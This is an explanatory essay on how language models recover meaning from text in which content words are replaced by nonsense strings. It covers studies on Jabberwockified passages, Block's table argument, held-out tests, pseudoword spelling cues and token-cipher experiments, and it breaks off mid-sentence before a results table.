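# How language models turn gibberish into meaning, and how to tell what they have learned

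## Why correct answers do not show what a model has learned

Large language models are programs trained on enormous collections of writing to predict what text comes next. They can translate, summarise and answer questions. They can also make sense of a good deal of gibberish, and researchers use this ability to study what the models have learned. When the words in a task are meaningless, a model that answers correctly must be using something it learned other than the meanings of those words.

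In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) took an unpublished text and replaced most of its content words with invented strings, keeping the word order, grammar words and endings such as -ed. "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which language models translated as "He dragged a spare chair". On its own, the nonsense sentence could equally mean that someone ate a toasted bagel. Only the surrounding passage narrows the meaning, and that passage is nonsense too. In it, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk" and then "thwuiffed down", much as someone might pull up a chair and sit down.

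A model could get this right in at least two ways, and the English it produced would be the same in both. It may have learned English grammar, and that a thing people pull up before they go down is a seat. Or it may have learned a large stock of phrases and matched the surviving grammar words to the nearest one. The text was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have stored it whole, but fiction has many similar phrases about people dragging chairs.

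### Tokens, layers and two kinds of learning

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It works on tokens, units of text that may be whole words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model swaps each token for a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the token's position, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

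A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from each token up to and including the current one. It scores each key against the query with a dot product, a number that tends to be high when two vectors point the same way, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Then it computes another vector from each of those tokens, scales it by the token's share, and adds the total to the current token's hidden state. This is how information about "cat" can reach "it" in "the cat slept because it was tired". The second part is a small network that transforms each hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

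Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how all these steps run, until the predictions improve. Researchers call this in-weight learning. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still adapt to a task from the prompt alone, which is called in-context learning. For example, given a few English sentences with their French translations and then one more English sentence, it will continue in French. The chair sentence requires both kinds of learning. English grammar and knowledge of how people use furniture have to come from the weights, because the prompt does not contain them. But the model has to use the prompt to work out that "zawk" is the thing people pull up, because the researchers had only just invented the word.

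### Words as points

Just as a list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with too many dimensions to draw, and distances work the same way in both. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with "age", "epoch" and "coffee". During training, the vectors for "age" and "epoch" become more alike because the two words appear in related contexts, while the vector for "coffee" moves away from both. The pattern of distances and directions among hidden states is the model's representational geometry.

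In that illustration, the points move because training changes the weights. Within a single prompt, the weights and each token's starting vector stay fixed, but the hidden states in later layers can change because attention mixes the context into them. For example, "bank" starts as the same vector after "river" and after "loan", but its hidden states in the two contexts can end up far apart.

A prompt might add "tea" to the three earlier words and use all four as names for rooms along a corridor, in the order coffee, epoch, tea, age. Coffee is then next to epoch, although its ordinary meaning is closer to tea. If, some way into the prompt, the hidden state for "coffee" is closer to that of "epoch" than to that of "tea", the hidden states have rearranged to fit the new roles. This would suggest that the layout is present in the hidden states, but it would not show that the model's answers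 depend on it.

### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses sensibly without understanding anything. Its programmers give it a list of every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is vast but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. The judge replies with C, and the machine does the same with the conversations that begin A, B, C. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

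Block was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity but, in his view, no intelligence, so he concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Even if we disagree with him about what counts as intelligence, his example shows that two systems could give the same reply to every question a judge might type within the hour and still work in entirely different ways. Asking more questions within that hour would not tell them apart. Block also imagines a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so his brilliant moves are no evidence of how well he plays chess.

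The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. Block estimated that there are 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and assumed that an hour of conversation contains a hundred sentences. The machine would then need (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Even a smaller version would be too large. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts the count at 10^400 for conversations of only 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Block replied that his machine needed only to be logically possible, because he was challenging a claim about a concept.

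Physical possibility matters when testing an actual model, and the size objection suggests how to test one. Any table that fits in a real computer covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the tester can look for an input that it does not cover. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12. A held-out test applies this idea by asking about items or combinations that were absent from the training data or the prompt.

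Yetman describes how Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Up to 99.99% of the moves it produced were legal. They then retrained it on data with a quarter of the game tree missing and tested it on ordinary games, and 99.98% of its moves were still legal. A table of stored move sequences would have had no entries for the missing quarter.

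Tests on large language models are rarely this clean. Their training data are so large that testers often cannot tell what is missing from them, and neural networks can memorise a great deal. Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which networks memorised the answers to huge sets of randomly labelled items, which had no rule to find. They suggest treating Block's table as the null hypothesis, the explanation to keep until evidence rules it out.

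Look-up also need not be exact. Yetman considers a translator that files words by their letter pairs. It has stored "kitten" with the French *chaton*, and when given "kitty" it finds enough shared pairs to return *chaton* again. Yetman says this filing scheme already counts as a kind of representation. That may be right about the word "representation", but it does not help a tester much, because matching letter pairs is still far from knowing about cats. Testing the translator on "moggy" would show the difference, because "moggy" shares no letter pairs with "kitten". So a held-out item has to be unfamiliar in the features that a simple matcher would use.

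Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, went further by designing a test in which relying on familiar patterns would hurt a model's performance. They described invented languages in plain English, with features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and gave no sample sentences. For every rule, at least one of the five models they compared showed clear evidence of following it. They conclude that surface statistics alone can't explain the results, but leave open what kind of abstraction the models used.

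### Four explanations for a right answer

Four explanations come up repeatedly when a model handles gibberish correctly. They can be compared to ways of getting around Toronto, an example Yetman uses for another purpose. The model may recall stored strings, like a person who has memorised the turns from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. It may copy from the prompt, like a person who reads the way off a signpost. It may have learned a mapping, like a person who knows a rule that leads to the Eaton Centre from any starting point. Or it may have learned a structure it can reuse, like a person with a map, which works for a trip between any two places.

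| Explanation | Prediction on held-out tests | Prediction inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of stored strings | Right on training items and close variants; fails on new items and gives the old answer when the prompt assigns a new one | The answer depends on weights tied to particular items, and the examples in the prompt matter little |
| Copying from the prompt | Right on new items if the prompt displays the answer; fails if it does not | Attention runs from the current token to an earlier match, and blocking that route removes the answer |
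| Learned mapping | Right on new items of the same kind; fails when the question changes | Many items pass through the same intermediate steps, which serve one kind of output |
| Reusable structure | Right on new items and on new questions about the same relations | Hidden states mirror the relations, and altering them shifts the answers to several tasks in matching ways |

Plain copying cannot explain the chair sentence, because the word "chair" appears nowhere in the nonsense passage. Recall of the whole passage is very unlikely. The translation fits all three remaining explanations, which are recall of stock phrases, a mapping from sentence patterns to meanings, and a reusable structure.

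Networks also mix these strategies. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters with their labels, then a third for the network to label. One of the first two always matched the third, and every character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore answer correctly by recalling the label from earlier training or copying it from the sequence, so accuracy on the training task could not show which strategy it used.

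Altered test sequences could distinguish copying from recall. In one, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1, which made stored labels useless. In another, they removed the matching character and its label from the prompt, leaving nothing to copy. In a third, they kept the right label but put it beside a randomly chosen character. In the last, they swapped the two labels, so that copying would give the new label and memory the old one. For a while the network copied the new labels. With more training it switched to the old ones, but it relied on seeing them in the prompt. When the right label was missing, the network barely beat chance. When the label was present, accuracy reached 98.7% whichever character it stood beside, against a chance level of 50%. The network had learned to search the prompt for the label it associated with the character from training, and to repeat that label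 if it was there.

Examining only part of this network's internals can also be misleading. In its copying phase, the network used an induction circuit, a pair of attention steps that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. A head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and a head in the second layer uses those marks to find the match. When the network changed strategy, the second-layer heads worked almost as before, and only the first-layer heads changed what they attended to. Someone who examined only the second-layer heads after the change could therefore have wrongly concluded that the network was still copying from the prompt.

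A test can also mislead if it holds out the wrong kind of data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the current state alone determines the odds of the next. When trained on few chains, the network stored each chain's odds, used the prompt to identify the chain, and predicted from memory. It could handle new sequences from those chains but failed on sequences from new chains, so a test that held out only sequences would have missed the failure. When trained on enough chains, the network instead estimated from the prompt what tended to follow the current state, a statistical form of copying, and this worked on new chains too. At intermediate numbers of chains, some networks first generalised and then returned to memorising as training went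 on. The memorising network also built a compact internal summary of which chain the prompt came from, so a model can have an orderly internal representation and still fail on anything truly new.

Mappings and reusable structures are the hardest pair to separate. Yetman reports an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a model sixty colour codes with their names and then asked it to name codes from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they rotated the whole scheme, which changed every pairing but kept the relations between colours, and 13% when they shuffled the pairings randomly. Recall of known pairs cannot explain the rotated result, and Yetman concludes that the model had learned the structure of colour space. The scores are modest, though the marking was strict (an answer of "wine"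 for "dark red" counted as wrong). A mapping that only turns codes into names could also produce these scores. To tell which the model had learned, one would have to test it on a different task with the rotated colours, such as picking which of three lies between the other two.

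## What models recover from text made of nonsense words

A well-known precedent for the chair sentence is "Jabberwocky", the poem Alice reads in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). After reading about "slithy toves" that gyre and gimble "in the wabe", she says the poem fills her head with ideas, although she can't tell what they are. The poem contains many clues to its meaning. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, note that many of its words are ordinary English, that "slithy" blends "slimy" with "lithe", and that "snicker-snack" sounds like what it describes. The grammar also shows that the wabe has to be a thing or a place, because toves can gimble in it.

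In 1903 the essayist Andrew Ingraham published the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes," which has English grammar but made-up nouns and a made-up verb. An English speaker can still work out that there can be several doshes and that a gostak distims them. Even young children use grammatical clues like these. In 1957 the psychologist Roger Brown showed three- to five-year-olds a picture of hands kneading confetti in a bowl. Children who heard "sibbing" took it to mean the kneading, while those who heard "any sib" chose the confetti and those who heard "a sib" chose the bowl.

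Linguists have since argued that whole sentence patterns carry meaning. People understand "He sneezed the napkin off the table" at once, although sneezing does not normally move napkins, because the pattern itself means that someone made something go somewhere. But patterns seem to give only broad meanings. "He lorped it on the molp" suggests that he put something somewhere, but he could have hung it, stacked it or parked it. As with the chair sentence, only the surrounding text can narrow the meaning further, and the two 2026 papers on nonsense text test how much it can.

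### How to make nonsense text

Lupyan and Yang made the same kind of replacement as in the chair passage. They used software that split each word into its dictionary form and its ending, then replaced only the dictionary forms of content words. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill." The software kept articles, pronouns, prepositions, most auxiliary verbs, numerals, punctuation and capital letters. Within a passage, a given word always became the same string. Lupyan and Yang call such text "Jabberwockified".

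The strings came from a database of English-like non-words and had three to nine letters. They are pronounceable because the researchers also want to give these texts to people, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report that truly random strings irritate human readers. Lupyan and Yang chose strings that resemble few real words and paired them with the original words at random, so if a string does look like an English word, the resemblance is more likely to mislead the model than to help it.

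### A football report, clue by clue

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a nonsense version of a passage from the sports site ESPN. In the original, the writer warned that the Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team, were trading for a player called Smith at his peak, after one excellent year and seven mediocre ones. The nonsense version changed the description of his excellent year from "recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards" to "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs".

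The word "he" and the ending -ed show that a man did something in the past. The numeral and the plural -s show that he did it to, or with, 88 countable things of some kind. The phrase "for 884 spelchs" adds a second count about ten times the first. A football receiver's season is usually summed up this way, as catches for yards, and ten yards a catch is an ordinary average. People rarely describe other achievements like this. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think that the model inferred football from these numbers, which then narrowed the possible meanings of the other words. A capitalised name after "with the" is probably a team. "Blything him a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose" is probably a contract offer, because it has the same pattern as "He baked her a muffin", which English uses for giving people things.

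| Nonsense text | Main clues | Model's translation | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 plonges | Numeral, plural ending | 88 receptions | 88 receptions |
| for 884 spelchs | Second, larger count after "for" | for 884 yards | for 884 yards |
| with the Phlal | Capital letter, "with the" | with the Eagles | with the Dolphins |
| a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose | Hyphen, dollar sign, an offer to "him" | a one-year deal for $12 million | a one-year extension for $12 million |
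| weashs of plulk scrowth | Plural ending, "of" | seasons of steady growth | years of relative mediocrity |

The model got the statistics and the structure of the contract right. It got the team names wrong, though the Eagles and the Dolphins play in the same league. The mistake in the last row is worse because it turns seven mediocre years into a record of improvement and so loses the writer's warning, which was the point of the passage. Grammar words and endings show that "plulk" describes "scrowth", but not whether the description is praise or criticism.

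This account of the clues is a reconstruction, because Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas did not remove the numbers from the football passage to test whether a model would still recover the yards. They did change a clue in another text, a Reddit post by someone who had bought *ontbijtspek* (literally "breakfast bacon") in a Dutch shop, tasted it, and wondered whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 model turned the nonsense version into a question about MSG from a Chinese grocery in the United States. It got nearly all the details wrong but recovered the situation, in which a couple buy something because of what it sits beside on the shelf, try it at home, then read the label and start to worry.

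The researchers then replaced "the Splud" with "the Netherlands" and left everything else as nonsense. Now the model wrote about *rookvlees*, a smoked beef sold beside the sliced sandwich meats. The poster's searches, which the model had previously placed in Google and Wikipedia, were now in English and Dutch, as in the original. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say that the only substantive difference left is beef instead of pork, but the translation also loses an instruction. The original packet says both that the meat is smoked and that the buyer should heat it thoroughly, and the translation keeps only the first. Restoring one word corrected several others, and the model could only have made those corrections by combining the grammar of the post with knowledge of Dutch food. However, this was a single post, and another run might have produced a different food.

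### How much of this is recall?

The ESPN passage went online on the day of the test and the Reddit post within a few days of it, so neither could have been in the training data. A third example may have been, because it comes from the published materials of a psychology experiment. It is a paragraph about American federal law overriding state law, and it mentions a Massachusetts law on hearing-aid labels. The models never recovered the hearing aids and usually wrote about something like cigarettes instead, which Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas take as a sign that the models were reconstructing the paragraph rather than remembering it. But when the researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK", Gemini 3 Pro's translation still named Massachusetts, although nothing in the text pointed to that state. The model may have guessed it from other writing about federal law, or it may have stored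 part of the paragraph.

Lupyan and Yang tested this more systematically with nine pairs of passages. One passage in each pair came from a source they knew to be in OpenAI's training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay on the same topic. They scored each translation by its similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. The familiar passages averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. They report that the difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out an advantage for familiar text.

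The model recovered one essay sentence especially well. The student had written that a film introduces "Chow Mo-wan, who moves into an apartment downtown with his spouse". The nonsense version replaced his name with "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", but the model's translation called him Chow. The model could not have worked out the name from grammar, so it must have recognised the film, which judging by these details is Wong Kar-wai's *In the Mood for Love*, and recalled the name. Testing a model on an unpublished essay therefore ensures that it can't recall the essay itself, but it may still recall facts about the essay's subject.

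In the opposite case, the model restored the start of Dickens's *Great Expectations* almost word for word, scoring 0.99. Lupyan and Yang argue that a "stochastic parrot" could not do this even if it had been trained on the novel. The phrase, from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, describes a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. The model did something impressive in identifying the novel from its grammar words and punctuation, but it then recited the text, so this is recall from an unusually poor cue. The only texts it restored perfectly were from its training data.

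### What 150 passages add

Lupyan and Yang's main test used 150 passages, fifty each from podcast transcripts, screenplays and fiction, averaging 557 tokens. In the prompt, they explained that nonsense words had replaced the content words and asked for a specific translation, without placeholders such as "something". The main results come from OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

They scored each translation by turning it and the original into vectors with another OpenAI model and measuring how similar the vectors were. Any two podcast transcripts will be somewhat alike, so they also compared each translation with a random original from the same genre. The average similarity was 0.59 with the translations' own originals and 0.43 with the random ones, so the model was recovering more about each passage than its genre. Podcasts were the hardest genre to recover. The model recovered general verbs such as "think",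 "know" and "want" best, while nouns were among the hardest words.

It is hard to tell how much meaning the average score of 0.59 represents. Lupyan and Yang warn that between about 0.3 and 0.7, a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and some right details. In one of their examples, the original sentence describes an old mare grazing in a hillside pasture and nipping at the grass as if better grass lay elsewhere. Given only the nonsense version of that sentence, the model wrote about a woman pacing about a small room, which scored 0.37. Given more of the passage, it wrote about a young person playing near a path, which scored 0.64. Neither version mentions a horse or grass, but both keep the idea of someone restless who wants something better than what is underfoot.

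They also degraded the texts further to find out which clues mattered:

| Change to the nonsense text | Effect on average similarity |
|---|---|
| Replace auxiliary verbs too | Lower |
| Replace auxiliary verbs and prepositions too | Lower |
| Put everything in lower case and remove numerals | Lower |
| Turn sentence endings into full stops and remove other punctuation | Lower |
| Replace every content word with "BLANK", keeping its ending | No detectable change |

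The first two results support the idea that grammar words constrain meaning, and passages with a higher share of these words were also easier to recover. The third result is relevant to the football example but inconclusive, because that test removed capitals and numerals together.

The last result, which surprised Lupyan and Yang, matters most for understanding what the model is doing. In ordinary nonsense text, a reader can track a string such as "zawk" through the passage, and each use narrows its meaning. "BLANK" removes that clue because every missing word looks the same, but the average score did not fall. So on average the model did not need to learn what each string stood for. It could fill the gaps from the surrounding grammar, using knowledge already in its weights. Results varied by text, with a few becoming unrecoverable and others improving, and words that occurred several times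 in the ordinary nonsense version were easier to translate. Even so, a good translation of nonsense text is weak evidence that a model has learned new words from the prompt.

Base models, which are trained only to predict text, could not do the task. Models further trained to follow instructions did it badly. Only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, succeeded, and Gemini 3 Pro did best. A reasoning model can guess a topic, check it against later sentences and start again if it does not fit. The ability may therefore depend on repeated trial and revision rather than a single pass through the layers.

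Lupyan and Yang call the models' performance "clearly superhuman", but they did not give people the same 150 passages. Their human evidence comes from *Rapid learning of word meanings from distributional and morpho-syntactic cues* (De Luca and Lupyan, 2019), in which adults read a nonsense children's story of about 600 words once, without looking back. The story used "stronk" in place of "cricket". When asked what "stronk" meant, 38% of the readers chose "an insect" from a list of options, compared with none of the people who had not read the story. People can evidently get more from such text than they feel they can. The models are probably better at it, since most readers can do very little with the legal paragraph, but nobody knows by how much.

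### Playing The Gostak

*The Gostak*, a text adventure that Carl Muckenhoupt released in 2001, lets a player experiment with nonsense words, while a translator of nonsense text gets one passage and can't ask questions about it. Muckenhoupt built the game world out of Ingraham's sentence, with English grammar and an invented vocabulary. The player types commands and has to work out what the words mean from the game's replies.

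Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had a language model play a text game written in nonsense words, with instructions to describe its situation and thoughts before each command. The model first tried "Inspect glauds", and the game replied, "That's not a dape I recognise." When the model tried "Vorl glauds", the game asked which of five glauds it meant, so "vorl" was a valid command. Later a gitch "tunked" the player, and the model tried to tunk it back but misspelled the word. After ten minutes of play, the model defined a "dape" as a valid command, which fits the game's first reply, and said "tunk" probably meant "strike" or "engage".

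Most of its other definitions were much vaguer. Six of the fourteen use some form of the word "interact", which could describe nearly anything a player does in a game. Dictionaries of the game's vocabulary have been available online and may be in the training data. The vague definitions do not look copied, but they also do not show that the model had worked out much. A better test would use a new game with a new vocabulary and count how many words the model can use correctly in situations it has not seen before.

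### Is pattern matching a kind of intelligence?

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, in reply to the common criticism that language models "merely" match patterns and that real thinking is something else. They compare nonsense text to a blurred word that is illegible alone but readable in a sentence. They also argue that people rely on patterns even where a simple rule is available. In Lupyan's earlier experiments, adults who could correctly define an even number still sometimes called 798 odd. On this view, logic and mathematics are possible because notation, diagrams and language let a pattern-matching brain handle larger and more abstract patterns.

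Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for the same thing in everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios and asked which outcome or cause was more likely. Irrelevant details affected both people and models. For example, people did better on questions about north and south when the landmark was a city than when it was a painting. Across question types, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the preferences of one mid-sized model, Gemma 4 12B. When the researchers disturbed neurons inside models, they found that neurons that responded to a scenario's specific content contributed more to this resemblance than neurons that responded to its abstract structure.

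This is good evidence that some models make humanlike mistakes for humanlike reasons. It is less clear that this account explains how models recover nonsense texts. The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, compared with 71% for people, and their answers resembled people's less. Only strong reasoning models succeed at recovering nonsense text, so the account may apply least to the models that can do it.

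In *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that none of the tasks in the first nonsense-text paper requires thinking. The legal paragraph kept the structure of a familiar text, and the model filled in the blanks with likely words. He adds that the meaning comes from the prompt, because a person wrote it. He also defends the parrot comparison, saying that Bender and her colleagues always accepted that models learn the forms of language.

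Salvaggio is right that a good translation doesn't show that a model thinks. His point about the prompt is less convincing, because the prompt didn't mention yards, sandwich meats or Chow. The model had to add those from its training. He could answer that these additions are just more statistics, and the disagreement is then partly about words. Zimmerman and colleagues observe that if patterns can be at any level of abstraction, almost everything a model does counts as pattern matching. The open question is which patterns the model uses, and Lupyan and Yang say they have "only the vaguest outlines" of an answer. The model might identify the topic first and then choose words to suit it, or it might translate small phrases first and infer the topic from them. Neither paper on nonsense text can show which route the model takes, because both examined only its input and output.

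An earlier study, *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025), looked inside models as they processed nonsense. It identified neurons that affected how models handled grammar, and found considerable overlap between those used for ordinary sentences and those used for Jabberwocky sentences. So models seem to process the grammar of nonsense with much of the same machinery they use for normal text. That would explain how a model can tell that "spelchs" is a plural noun, but not how it recovers the word "yards".

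## Choosing gibberish that recall and spelling cannot solve

Lupyan and Yang's "BLANK" test showed that a model can translate nonsense text well without learning what any of the nonsense words stand for. To find out whether a model can learn a new meaning from a prompt, a tester has to rule out other ways to get the answer, including recalling stored text, using the surrounding words and, less obviously, using the spelling of the strings.

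### Are invented words blank?

A language model usually receives an invented word such as "zawk" as several familiar pieces, although a reader sees one unfamiliar word. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of frequent letter sequences and builds every new word out of them. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, give two invented Italian words as examples. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and -etta is a real Italian ending for small things. It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which suggests a meaning in Italian. The first word therefore gives a model more clues to a possible meaning, even though a tester might consider both words equally meaningless.

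Tokenisers can also hide hints that people notice. Several English words for shining begin with gl-, such as "glitter", "glow" and "glisten". GPT-4o's tokeniser keeps "gl" as a separate piece in "glitter" but splits "glisten" into "g" and "listen", which hides the pattern and adds an irrelevant word.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models respond to the spelling of invented words as people do, using two earlier Italian experiments with 60 people and 50 questions each. In the first, people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. In the second, they saw an invented word, such as "troganerio", and chose between two real ones, *plotone* (platoon) and *assessore* (councillor). In every question, one option was closer to the given word according to fastText, an older program that computes a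 vector for any string from all its overlapping runs of letters.

In the first experiment, five language models agreed with individual people's choices between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where chance was 50%. Only one result was reliably above chance, from Minerva-7B, the one model whose training data were largely Italian. FastText agreed with people 66.3% of the time. The models did better when choosing between real words. Four beat chance with at least one version of the prompt, and the best reached 59.7%, compared with 58.1% for fastText. But a stronger spelling hint, as measured by fastText, made agreement with people more likely only for DeepSeek-R1, and only in the second experiment.

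The comparison favours fastText, because the original researchers had used it to choose the questions. People also often disagreed with one another. The average spread of their answers was about that of a 71–29 split, so even a program that always picked the majority answer would have agreed with individuals only about 70% of the time. The models' answers were unstable too. Each model answered every question three times, and o4-mini gave the same answer all three times on only 16% to 32% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The study is good evidence that these models are less sensitive than people to faint spelling hints in Italian, but they may pick up more in English, which dominates their training data.

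### Words with hints built in

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *Iconicity in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 to invent words for a fictional South American tribe whose language uses sound symbolism, in which a word's sound suggests its meaning. For each of 68 meanings, GPT-4 described a suitable sound and then made up a word. For "movement", it proposed long vowels and flowing consonants and invented "looana".

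The researchers then showed 672 Czech and German speakers two real words and two invented ones and asked them to match each invented word to a real one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored between 66% and 73%, depending on their language and the word list. In an earlier study, Czech speakers had scored only 57% to 61% on real words from Turkish, Japanese and Hindi. GPT-4 scored 75% and 80% on the two lists it had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not helped write them, scored 78% and 82%, so the models were not just recognising their own inventions.

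The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. GPT-4 invented its words to convey particular meanings, while a program generated the Italian ones only to look like Italian. Word length was also a strong clue in GPT-4's lists, because long invented words tended to go with long real words. It predicted the models' success better than any other feature that Marklová and colleagues measured. The Italian experiments matched the options for length to remove that clue, although the match was sometimes loose, as with "enfi" and "mavinchi". The studies also measured different things. The GPT-4 study counted correct meanings, while the Italian one counted agreement with people who often disagreed with each other. Models can evidently use strong hints that were put into a word deliberately, but they make little use of weak, accidental ones.

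The earlier paper *Signal in Noise* (Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues, 2022) examined a different property, how much a string looks like a word. It used CharacterBERT, a language model that reads letters directly and so avoids the problem of token pieces. The model was given 40,000 English words, 40,000 random letter strings of similar lengths and 20,000 pronounceable invented words. On a scale from 0 to 1 along the direction that best separated real words from random strings, the typical real word scored 0.75, the typical invented word 0.50 and the typical random string 0.17. A simple classifier could tell unseen words from unseen random strings with 98.9% accuracy. Forced to choose between the two groups for each invented word, it labelled 12,894 as words and 7,106 as random.

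This shows that strings without meaning can differ systematically inside a model, not that CharacterBERT found meanings in random strings. If a tester uses pronounceable strings in one condition and random letters in another, the hidden states may differ for that reason alone.

The best protection against spelling hints is to assign strings to meanings at random, as Lupyan and Yang did, and to repeat the test with new assignments. Testers can also measure the hints by showing a model the strings without context and asking it to match them to their meanings. If the model reliably scores above chance, the strings themselves give away something about their meanings.

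### Swapping letters

Enciphering real text avoids the need to invent words. *Rashid* (2026) creates new languages by consistently replacing each letter of a well-documented language with another. This is reversible in principle, but *Rashid* reports that language models could not undo it even with step-by-step instructions. That suits the paper's aim of making models learn the new language from the dictionaries and other materials supplied. It is a poor test of whether models can work out a cipher, because swapping letters also breaks words into unusual tokens. A model might fail because those tokens obscure the letters rather than because it can't learn the rule.

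A transformer trained on letter ciphers can do much better. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025), the prompt pairs enciphered letters with their originals, and the model has to decode another letter. It was often right even when that letter had not appeared in the prompt. It can't have memorised the keys, because there are 26! (about 2^88) and almost certainly no key came up twice. But training would have taught it how common each English letter is, and the prompt shows which letters already belong to other symbols, so it could make a good guess by elimination. The model learned a procedure during training and applied it to a new key, which is less than learning what a cipher is from the prompt alone.

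### Swapping whole tokens

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces whole tokens with other tokens from the model's vocabulary. This keeps the tokens intact and lets the researchers use models not trained on ciphers.

Fang and colleagues wanted to separate two things that happen when a prompt contains worked examples. In task recognition, which they call "task retrieval", the model uses the examples to identify a task it has already learned. Given a few film reviews marked positive or negative, it identifies the task as judging sentiment and does it as usual. In task learning, the model works out a new rule from the examples. Pan and colleagues (2023) had tried to measure task learning by replacing the labels "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols. Fang and colleagues object that the model could still recognise the task from the readable reviews, so they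 enciphered the reviews and kept the original labels.

The main condition uses a bijective cipher. Each token has one fixed replacement and no two tokens share a replacement, so a reader who knew the key could recover the original text. The comparison condition uses an irreversible replacement, which picks a new random token every time a word occurs. With four tokens, for example, the cipher might replace "great" with "lamp", "lamp" with "soup", "soup" with "broken", and "broken" with "great". Every "great" would then become "lamp", whereas the irreversible replacement could turn two occurrences of "great" into different tokens.

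| Original review | Bijective cipher | Irreversible replacement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is great | The soup is lamp | The broken is soup | positive |
| The lamp is broken | The soup is great | The great is soup | negative |
| This soup is great | This broken is lamp | This great is broken | positive |
| My kettle is broken | My kettle is great | My kettle is soup | model must answer |

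The right answer for the last review is "negative". Under the bijective cipher, a model that relies on ordinary English will answer "positive", because the review now reads "My kettle is great". To get it right by decoding, the model has to reverse the cipher, which turns "great" back into "broken", and then judge the sentiment. If c is the cipher, h is the ordinary judgement and x′ is the enciphered review, the answer is h(c⁻¹(x′)). The irreversible replacement has no inverse. "Soup" stands for "great" in the first review and "broken" in the second, so the model can't use it to work out which word described the kettle.

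In the real experiments, Fang and colleagues replaced part of the vocabulary, in a proportion that varied by dataset. At 50%, "been sent back to the tailor for some major alterations" became "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody". They left punctuation alone and swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency, so that the model would not encounter a sudden run of rare words. Where possible, they chose worked examples that contained the test item's enciphered tokens, because the model might otherwise have had no chance to learn them.

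### How large is the gap?

Both conditions replace the same tokens, so they leave the same amount of readable English. Fang and colleagues therefore treat the difference in accuracy between them as an estimate of task learning. They used four datasets: film reviews (SST-2) and Amazon beauty-product reviews, where the model judges sentiment; HellaSwag, where it picks the best of four endings to a description; and WinoGrande, where it decides which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2 9B. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose as follows from the irreversible to the bijective condition:

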